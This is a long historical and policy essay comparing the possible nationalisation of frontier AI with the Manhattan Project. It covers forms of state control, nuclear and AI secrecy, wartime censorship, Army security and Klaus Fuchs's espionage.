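# Would states take over dangerous AI as they took over the atomic bomb?

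## What a state takeover of AI would mean

University physicists worked out the basic science behind the atomic bomb, and in 1942 the United States Army took over the effort to turn that science into a weapon, in what was called the Manhattan Project. A state takeover of artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that a government similarly took over the development of the most capable AI systems, which private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now build.

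The Manhattan Project is the usual model for what a government does when a technology looks dangerous enough. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that nuclear weapons have become the dominant analogy for AI, ahead of electricity, the Industrial Revolution and many others. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a state AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and in February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Some calls for state control come from people who dislike the idea of an arms race. Ackerman (2026), for example, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the technology out of the hands of "oligarchs".

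People were calling for new Manhattan Projects before they worried about AI. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, traced the phrase through a large collection of digitised books. It was rare during the Cold War and spread after the Soviet Union fell. People have since wanted Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power and nutritional supplements. Wellerstein objects that they mostly mean a large public investment, whereas secrecy was the policy that shaped everything in the real project.

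A state could take control of AI and still fail to keep the knowledge from others, as happened with the atomic bomb. The US government controlled the bomb project very tightly, but Wellerstein writes that the secrecy kept out Congress and the American public, "but not Joseph Stalin". President Roosevelt paid for the early research out of discretionary funds, and officials scolded congressmen who tried to audit the work and sent them away. Soviet intelligence still got deep into the project.

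### Five forms of control

A government can control a technology in five ways, singly or together:

- It can own it. The US government agreed in August 2025 to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, one of the holdings described in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.
- It can direct the work by contract. The Manhattan Project relied on industrial contractors for much of its engineering and construction.
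- It can compel supply. During the Korean War the government used a new law, the Defense Production Act, to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, recounts.
- It can decide who may have access. In 2022 the Biden administration began to restrict China's access to the most advanced chips.
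- It can impose secrecy on the information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave nuclear secrets a classification of their own, Restricted Data.

Nationalisation means transferring a private company or its assets to the state, so ownership gets most of the attention, but other forms of control may matter more. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the US government wants only certain kinds of control over AI, chiefly where national security is at stake, and can get them without owning anything. The essay uses "soft nationalisation" to mean growing government control over companies that stay in private hands. Its case against a full takeover is largely practical. Several of the companies were already worth more than $1 trillion each when the essay appeared, their AI laboratories are closely integrated with the rest of the business, and an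 attempt to seize them would meet enormous legal and political resistance.

In a comment on the essay, a reader called Akash objected that these are reasons for leaving a normal industry alone. He expected that a government frightened enough of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would find a way round the law and the cost. The reply was that even if full nationalisation came eventually, officials might take three to five years to become as concerned as AI safety researchers are, and the government would try some milder measures in the meantime. A reply to another reader added that whether full nationalisation followed would probably depend on how well those measures worked. That seems right, but it leaves open how a frightened government would judge success. The outcome depends mainly on how alarmed officials become and how quickly.

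*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls nationalisation very unlikely, partly because the US government has had little interest in it or experience of it for decades. The point about interest is now out of date. CBS News reports that the second Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, and an analyst at the Cato Institute, a think tank, says it did so without approval from Congress. In July 2026, Moon relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of a 5% public stake in each leading AI company (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

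But a 5% stake in a laboratory gives a state far less control than running it would. The government's "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions, probably gives it more say over that company than a tenth of the shares gives it over Intel. A state could also directly control a centralised AI project without literally nationalising any company, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out.

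The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the United States is already on the path of soft nationalisation, and cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which drew on the Defense Production Act. This example is weaker than it sounds. Rozenshtein explains that the order used the part of the Act that lets the government gather information, and making companies report what they are doing is a much smaller step than telling them what to do. The order is also no longer in force.

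### What there was to keep secret about the bomb

In *Loose Talk*, Shapin (2021) describes a secret as knowledge that some people mean to keep from certain others. The bomb involved several kinds of secrets, some easier to keep than others.

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron, one of the particles that make up the nucleus of an atom, strikes a heavy nucleus and splits it, which releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, the process multiplies in a chain reaction. A bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain this reaction. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the useful form, uranium-235, and separating it takes vast industrial plants because it is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium is made from uranium in a nuclear reactor, and chemists can then extract it.

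Most of the physics behind the atomic bomb was never secret. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published almost at once. According to Secrecy News (2021), Hans Bethe, a physicist who worked on the bomb, thought its basic idea involved no secrets, though he felt otherwise about the later hydrogen bomb.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts the fact that a bomb could be built among the most important secrets, although it amounts to a single yes or no. Before 1945 no government knew whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost. Ord compares the position to an auction in which every bidder pays and only a high enough bid wins anything. A state could spend heavily, stop short, and get nothing. The United States could not use the bomb without revealing that one could be built, and that knowledge removed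 much of the risk for other states. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima.

Engineering design was a more ordinary secret, the sort that sits in drawings and calculations and that a government can lock up. The production of fissile material was only partly a matter of secrets. On Ord's figures the American programme cost $1.83 billion, about $30 billion in the money of 2016. Oak Ridge, the site that separated uranium, took 60% of the spending and Hanford, which made plutonium, took 20%. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, took 4%. A country that obtained every document from Los Alamos would still have had nearly all of the bill to pay. (Money understates the scientists' part, as Ord says himself, because talented physicists were scarce and cheap.)

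There was also tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and that documents do not fully convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that nobody has made explicit and perhaps nobody can. The best evidence for its importance comes from the United States. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes this episode and adds that an American laboratory needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. A lack of tacit knowledge may not fully explain Livermore's failures, because the new designers were also deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials.

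MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. But Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive, and seldom stops it. He also points out that the need for tacit knowledge shrinks with time. For example, laboratories once relied on the one technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA, but now they buy a machine to do it.

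### What there is to keep secret about AI

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images, or the state of a computer screen and produces an output. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Before training, the weights are random and the output is nonsense.

Training sets a model's weights. To train a language model, a program feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. The program repeats this over trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or solutions that pass an automated check.

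Training an AI model produces a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Whoever copies the file has the model and can run it on a small fraction of the chips that trained it. The atomic bomb had no close equivalent. Soviet scientists who had the American plans still had to build a nuclear industry, which took them four years, whereas a thief who had the weights could skip training, the most expensive step.

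Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and they cannot recall downloaded copies. Releasing the weights does not necessarily reveal the algorithmic secrets used to produce them, which are unpublished methods for training better models or training models more cheaply. These secrets are the closest thing in AI to the bomb's engineering design, and some are brief enough to explain in one conversation. A rival that steals the weights has the current model, and learning the algorithmic secrets would also help it build the next one.

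Evidence of feasibility matters in AI too. A developer deciding whether to pay for a huge training run faces something like Ord's auction, and a competitor's success shows that the spending can produce results. But the United States had military reasons to hide its progress until it used the bomb, while a company that wants customers has strong reason to announce what its model can do.

Chips and data centres are roughly to AI what Oak Ridge and Hanford were to the atomic bomb, the costly physical stage of the work. Data centres are hard to hide, so a government that wants to hold others back at this stage restricts the supply of chips, as the United States did in 2022. How to make the chips is a guarded secret, but it mostly belongs to companies other than the AI developers.

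Staff have tacit know-how, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running or of what has gone wrong when a large training run starts to fail. What a thief could do with stolen files depends heavily on how much of this know-how there is and how quickly it is built into standard software, as DNA copying was built into a machine.

### Five ways to lose a technical secret

Spying is the best-known way for secrets to leak. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed documents from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and Wellerstein, in an interview with D'Agostino (2021), conceded that such written information has some value. A spy who copies an AI model's weights gets the finished product, and nothing appears to be missing because the owner still has the original.

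Publishing a secret reveals it to anyone who reads the publication. In 1939 a French team published its results on the chain reaction in *Nature* over the objections of Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first thought of such a reaction, and Ord judges that nobody could contain the news after this. But a 1940 American paper relevant to making plutonium didn't help the Soviet programme until three years later, when its spies learned why plutonium mattered. An AI company can publish a method in a paper or release a whole model as open weights, and people need much less understanding to use the weights than to use a published method.

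Nuclear weapons technology is sold less often than AI. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan offered Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, though Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it. AI companies sell access to their models every day, which makes distillation possible. A customer asks a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers, giving it some of the same abilities. The customer never sees the original model's weights. A company can forbid distillation in its terms of service and watch for suspicious patterns of use, but it still has to give customers the answers they pay for.

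Staff who leave take with them tacit knowledge that stolen documents can't supply. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, struggled to build one from published papers and did better by hiring someone from the Berkeley group that had invented it. Decades later, Iran appears to have gained expertise in much the same way from a former Soviet weapons scientist. An AI researcher who changes employers still remembers the old laboratory's methods, even if a contract forbids sharing them.

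Independent rediscovery, in which people without access work out the secret themselves, is the hardest to prevent. After news of fission got out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw that a chain reaction was possible, all within about a week. In 1940 and 1941, American, German and British scientists separately worked out that plutonium should work in a bomb. Rediscovery doesn't always happen. The Soviet programme missed plutonium until its spies reported it. But when an outsider does succeed, it becomes unclear what the government was protecting. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises this question about Howard Morland, a writer with no security clearance who pieced together the secret of the hydrogen bomb.

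Secrecy can even prompt rivals to start looking for the technology being hidden. Ord writes that in 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb.

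## How atomic research passed from universities to the United States Army

Physicists began keeping atomic research secret before any government took much interest in it. From 1939 officials gradually took over the research and the secrecy, first through a civilian office and then, in 1942, through the Army.

### The physicists' own secrecy

Leo Szilard wanted secrecy before anyone knew about fission. In 1934 he patented the idea of a neutron chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. A year later he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists were unenthusiastic, Weart (1976) writes in *Scientists with a secret*, partly because they suspected he wanted money from the patent. They also thought his reaction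 could not work, and their doubts were partly justified. Szilard was assuming a nuclear process that nobody had yet observed, and many of his ideas about it were wrong, Wellerstein told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*.

Fission turned out to be the process Szilard needed for a chain reaction. He was in New York by the time news of its discovery reached him in January 1939, and he asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission work quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume that it would happen and take precautions.

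On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that fission might release enough neutrons to make bombs possible, and that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on the subject. He added that he might send a cable about it later. Two days afterwards Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie on other business and mentioned that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French physicists assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits.

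The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the editor not to print them yet. Fermi disliked this but went along with the majority. Szilard and his friends now proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals hold them back. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Within days the plan had the support of two leading British physicists, the main competing group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that it would work but joined, which left only the French still to agree.

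Joliot-Curie refused in early April, and Weart gives several reasons. He believed in open science. He doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as he knew, two refugees had thought up. If his group kept quiet while others published, it might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French result, so the secret seemed to be out.

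On 22 April his group published its estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. (The true figure is about 2.5.) In response, the British physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and start experiments. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two colleagues wrote separately to the War Office. Soviet scientists may have reacted too, though Weart is less sure.

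The French were wrong to think that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, though it's easy to sympathise with them. Only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. The two groups might have kept the number to themselves for some months, but probably not for much longer, because so many physicists had already seen that a chain reaction was possible and knew which quantity they had to measure.

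When war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's new Uranium Committee to take charge of secrecy, and proposed a fund to compensate young physicists whose careers would suffer if they couldn't publish. The committee rarely met and did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

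Szilard was already keeping research out of print, one paper at a time. He held back his own calculations on nuclear reactors and talked a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, into withholding a thesis that was already in proof. When he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, took Szilard's side. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Turner didn't realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb, but he agreed to hold the paper back.

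On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, reporting that they had made neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium. They had not connected it with fission. The letter drew protests from as far away as Britain.

The letter helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin who had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, settle the matter. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him any paper that touched on fission. His committee circulated each one by mail, released the harmless ones and held back the rest, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates. The promise mattered because scientists mostly feared losing credit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, although no law or official backed it.

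The censorship held back the most important paper of the following year. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to *Inference*. Censorship also spread well beyond fission. *TIME* reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research to print.

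### Whether the silence worked

Historians have usually cited the carbon measurement as the great success of the physicists' secrecy. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce.

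Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as an area, measured for carbon in millibarns. Anderson and Fermi got 3.0 millibarns in the spring of 1940 and kept the number secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg got 7.5. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, so their figure left almost no margin, and Bothe judged graphite unsuitable. The German programme turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart thought that publishing the American number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020) also treats Bothe's result as an error. Bothe found that neutrons diffused about 35 centimetres through his graphite, when the correct value was about 50.

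Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and came to a different conclusion. Bothe and Fermi both calculated absorption from the diffusion length L, using the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where σₐ is absorption, N is the number of atoms in a given volume, and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Both men used a value for σₛ of about 4 barns. The modern value is 4.93, and because σₛ is in the denominator, a value that is too small makes the absorption come out too large. Everyone's figures were therefore off by roughly a fifth, on both sides of the war.

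After correcting for this, Park and colleagues find that Bothe's graphite had a neutron absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the graphite the Americans eventually used in their first reactor. When they simulated Bothe's experiment with the impurities that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found in the same material, the result agreed with Bothe's measurement to within 1%. So Bothe's figure of 35 centimetres was about right for the graphite he had. That graphite contained several times as much boron as the best American material, and boron absorbs neutrons strongly.

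Heating graphite drives off many impurities but leaves the boron, so a manufacturer has to start with clean coke. The Americans found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, then used substitutes of worsening quality while its steel industry was short of all kinds of coke. Hanle reported the boron contamination in April 1941. The German Army knew about it when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

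The Germans would have learned from the American measurement that pure carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted this in 1939, with a figure of 3 millibarns. A measurement would have been more persuasive and might have prompted a harder search for clean graphite, but it wouldn't have supplied the coke needed to make it. Soviet physicists had even published the moderating properties of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, Ord notes, and apparently nobody who needed the information took it in.

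I can't be avoided that some doubt remains about what German industry could have done.

Siemens made Bothe's graphite. Its scientific records ended up under Soviet occupation, and a Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer material in 1940. Even so, the case that the secret measurement was a turning point looks weak. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study of Szilard, similarly concludes that his secrecy as a whole probably slowed the Germans somewhat, but that they fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

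The halt in publication also alerted a Soviet physicist to the secret work. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one. According to a short biography, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, which looks too early because Breit's committee only began its work that summer.

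Flerov's letter was probably less influential than its fame suggests. The Wilson Center attributes Stalin's decision to start a small weapons programme, in late 1942 or early 1943, to both his scientists and intelligence reports. Soviet scientists had also learned from open publications. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* drew on recent papers, most of them published abroad, to propose military use of atomic energy.

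### From a committee to the Army

The US government took over in several steps, and for the first two years it moved slowly. In October 1939 President Roosevelt received the letter that Szilard had drafted with Albert Einstein, warning that uranium might make a new kind of bomb. He set up the Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, to pay for experiments to find out whether reactors or bombs could be built in time for the war. Popular histories often start the Manhattan Project here. Wellerstein told Grace that he doubts the letter made much difference to when the bomb was built, because another part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee.

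In June 1940, as France was falling, Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Vannevar Bush, an engineer and research administrator, led the committee, which absorbed Briggs's. A year later it became part of the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development, also under Bush. The government now kept fission research secret, but civilians still ran it. By about 1941 the American scientists had concluded that reactors were probably feasible and that a bomb was probably too difficult.

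British scientists persuaded the Americans that an atomic bomb was feasible. In 1941 a British committee known as MAUD reported that the United States could build a uranium bomb, though it would be too expensive for Britain. The Americans had been thinking about bombs that used slow neutrons, in which the heat would blow the uranium apart before much of it could react. The British had realised that fast neutrons would work. They sent the report to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. When no reply came, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why, and made the case directly to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley and other influential Americans.

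Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war. Roosevelt told him to speed up the research and find out what a bomb would cost, but to come back for approval before building any plants. He also restricted discussion of policy to a handful of people. Bush then removed fission research from the old committee's control, in what Wellerstein calls "something of a coup".

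The Army became involved because the work now required building factories. In 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb would cost about $400 million and that production might start around the end of 1944. The Army Corps of Engineers had experience with construction on this scale, which university scientists lacked. That August it set up an office in New York called the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the project its name. In September it put Leslie Groves, the officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge, and the project received a top priority rating for scarce materials. The government had spent about $15 million on the bomb in the previous three years, and it spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

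### A takeover by contract

The Army had no atomic industry to seize. No company made fissile material, and even graphite makers had never sold the quantities Szilard wanted. So the government paid universities and firms to create the industry. The University of California ran Los Alamos under contract, and the University of Chicago ran the laboratory where Fermi built the first reactor. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated the main plants at Oak Ridge. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, to avoid the accusations of war profiteering it had faced after 1918.

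The government owned the new plants and paid essentially all of the Manhattan Project's costs, while private contractors ran the work and employed nearly all of its recorded workforce. This makes the project an awkward precedent for a government takeover of AI, because the laboratories and data centres already exist and their private owners paid for them.

The state could still be forceful with companies that had something it needed. In May 1942 Fermi tested graphite made from the Pennsylvania coke and got a multiplication factor of 0.995, meaning each generation of neutrons was 99.5% as large as the one before. The reaction would sustain itself at 1, which a larger pile of slightly purer graphite would reach. The small firm that made the graphite couldn't supply 250 tons by the end of the year. The physicist Norman Hilberry went to a much larger company, National Carbon, and told its president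 that he could get the order the highest priority in war production.

The next morning a liaison officer telephoned to say that Washington had instructed him "to do what you tell me to do and shut up". As Park and colleagues recount, the War Production Board commandeered National Carbon's capacity within the week. The company raised the temperature of its furnaces and had its workers' clothes washed in soap without boron. The last shipment arrived on 2 December 1942, and Fermi's reactor worked that day. The government got what it needed without nationalising National Carbon, by deciding what the company made and who got it first.

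It also sought raw materials abroad. By Ord's figures, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. This advantage couldn't last, because low-grade ore is common.

### Money and people

Spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944 and came to about 0.4% of US GDP for that year. Up to the end of the war, the project cost only as much as nine days of American war spending, but that spending was enormous, and hardly anyone outside the project could ask where its share went. The final bill was around five times Bush's estimate. Wellerstein argues in his article for the Federation of American Scientists that secrecy hid the overrun, since the sums could grow without a public request to Congress.

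Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, reports from a once-secret personnel document that the project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, less than two years after the Army took charge. In an average month, about 20% of construction workers at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge left, citing reasons such as illness, bad working conditions and better jobs elsewhere. Contractors had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that roughly 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. The estimate is rough because he assumed a constant turnover rate and some people may have been hired twice. It implies that close to 1% of the American labour force worked on the secret project, and that most of them left.

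Most of these people knew no important secrets. Scientists were a small part of the workforce, between 6,000 and 10,000 people by an estimate that Ord quotes, and far fewer understood the whole design.

### How the Army kept the secret

Groves relied mainly on compartmentalisation, which meant giving each worker only the information needed for their task. A machine operator at Oak Ridge could watch dials for a year without learning that the plant separated uranium. Badges showed how much a person was allowed to know. At Los Alamos, according to the Nuclear Museum, senior scientists with white badges could attend lectures where Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reviewed the project's progress and main problems. The Army allowed this large exception to compartmentalisation at the site where it most needed new ideas.

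Scientists complained that the rules slowed them down. After the war Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months, because people who held different parts of the answer couldn't talk to each other. His estimate can't be checked, and he and Groves detested each other. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, gave a more concrete example of soldiers who did calculations without knowing what they were for. He recalled that they solved three problems in nine months before they were told the purpose, and nine in three months afterwards. They also reorganised how they worked, so knowing the purpose doesn't explain all of the improvement.

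Germany had a similar problem. Its Army distributed reports on a need-to-know basis, and Park and colleagues find that Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had discovered boron in his graphite. If Bothe had known this and used a better value for scattering, he could have reached almost the same figure for carbon as the Americans later used.

Censors at Los Alamos read all the mail and removed anything about the site's location or work. From 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspaper editors not to mention atomic energy or atom smashing, but it had no power to force them. One newspaper report gave the name and location of a secret site and identified Oppenheimer as its director. The government also exerted control through patents. Its contracts gave it rights over what scientists and companies invented, and its lawyers filed applications that the Patent Office kept secret,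 so no contractor could claim to own part of the bomb after the war.

Vetting was an enormous clerical job. In the comments under his article, Wellerstein writes that by 1942 the military as a whole was sending the FBI 110,000 name-check requests a month, and that Oak Ridge and Hanford turned away a great many applicants.

At first the project had only a small security section, which handled guards, clearances and training. Tagg's *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (2016) describes how it brought in agents of the Army's Counter Intelligence Corps in February 1943. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports the totals from an official history of the project, declassified in 2014: more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached someone unauthorised, about 200 suspected cases of sabotage and about 100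 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) described the 100 espionage cases as "confirmed", which the history's wording doesn't support.

It's hard to tell from these numbers how well the system worked, because a large count could mean many spies or only many investigators. The Axis powers learned little, but Wellerstein attributes this largely to their weak intelligence work inside the United States, since they missed several leaks they could have read. The New York Times found a more serious gap in the Army's account of its own security. Officers boasted that they had guarded the bomb more drastically than any other secret of the war, but they had largely failed to see that the Soviet Union, their ally, was trying to steal the secret.

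## Klaus Fuchs and the other atomic spies

The Soviet Union's best source inside the Manhattan Project was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Germany because he was a communist. British officials cleared him for secret work in 1941, and the Americans later accepted that clearance. He spied for about seven years. At least three other Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos during the war.

### A refugee in Birmingham

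In 1932 the German Social Democrats expelled Fuchs, then a student at Kiel, for offering to speak on behalf of the communist presidential candidate. He joined the Communist Party that year. When he went to disrupt a Nazi gathering, people there beat him up and threw him into a river. In February 1933 he was on a train to a secret party meeting in Berlin when he read that the Reichstag had burned. He guessed that the government would blame its opponents, took the hammer and sickle off his lapel and went into hiding. He reached England that September.

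Fuchs took a doctorate at Bristol and then worked at Edinburgh with Max Born, a leading physicist and fellow refugee. In June 1940 the police detained him as an enemy alien. The government held him on the Isle of Man and then in a Canadian camp, where he joined a communist discussion group. Born lobbied for his release, and by January 1941 Fuchs was back in Edinburgh.

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, needed help with the theory of an atomic bomb. In a passage quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, he recalled that most competent theoreticians were already busy with something important, and that he knew and respected Fuchs's work. Officials hesitated to clear Fuchs and told Peierls not to tell him what the job was about. Peierls objected that theoretical work couldn't be done that way.

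Peierls later wrote that Fuchs got a full clearance and started in May 1941. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on a researcher's blog, argues instead that Fuchs started before he was cleared, that the clearance took several months, and that some officers of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, were later horrified at how carelessly the ministries had acted. In 1942 Fuchs became a British subject and signed a declaration under the Official Secrets Act.

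### Seven years of spying

Fuchs volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union, in late 1941 according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* and in 1942 according to the National Archives. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Fuchs thought that the Soviets, now Britain's allies, had a right to know about the bomb. He approached Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German communist in London, who put him in touch with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence.

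After three meetings with a GRU officer from the embassy, Fuchs got a courier, so he no longer had to invent reasons to travel to London. The courier was Kuczynski's sister Ursula, a GRU major codenamed Sonya. They met regularly in Banbury, Oxfordshire. At this stage he mostly passed on theoretical work from Birmingham, much of it his own, including research on separating uranium-235.

In late 1943 Fuchs and Peierls moved to New York with a team of British scientists. They worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium that the Army planned to use at Oak Ridge. Fuchs was a consultant to the Kellex Corporation, which designed the plant, and he developed the theory of its control system. Early in 1944 he began meeting Harry Gold, a chemist from Philadelphia whom he knew only as Raymond. Gold reported after their first meeting that Fuchs had told him about two methods of separation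 and when each might be ready. Fuchs also said that the Americans were keeping a great deal from the British.

After Fuchs joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos in August 1944, the Americans kept much less from him. He worked on the plutonium bomb there and gave Gold a description of it, including its main dimensions. He also passed on how much fissile material a bomb needed and roughly how fast the United States was making it. From these figures Soviet officials could estimate how many bombs the Americans had, which was one of the most important secrets of the early Cold War. In June 1945 he told Gold that the United States would test the bomb in July and meant to use it on Japan.

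Fuchs stayed at Los Alamos into 1946 and then became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's new atomic research establishment. From late 1947 to the spring of 1949 he met a Soviet officer, Alexander Feklisov, six times. Fuchs gave him results from American tests in the Pacific, more production data and what he knew about work on a hydrogen bomb.

### How the British caught him

Fuchs was discovered because the Soviets were careless with their codes. Soviet missions abroad encrypted telegrams with one-time pads, which were sheets of random digits. A clerk turned the message into numbers and added the digits on a sheet to them. The result is unreadable without the sheet, as long as nobody uses the same sheet twice. But during the war the Soviet authorities duplicated some sheets. If two messages were encrypted with the same sheet, subtracting one from the other removes the random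 digits and leaves a mixture of the two original messages, which a patient codebreaker can begin to separate.

The American project that did this, with British help, was called Venona. Some of the messages it recovered reported on Gold's meetings with a scientist codenamed Rest. Investigators narrowed the candidates to two members of the British team, Fuchs and the man who had hired him, Peierls. During 1949 it became clear that the spy was Fuchs.

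MI5 could not use this evidence in court without revealing Venona. From July 1949 its officers opened Fuchs's letters and listened to his telephone calls, but they found nothing. They needed him to confess, so they sent William Skardon, a former policeman, to talk to him. Fuchs's father had just accepted a post at Leipzig, in communist East Germany, which gave MI5 a plausible reason for the interview. In December Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew about his spying, and Fuchs denied it. On 24 January 1950 Fuchs confessed to Skardon, saying that his conscience had compelled him to.

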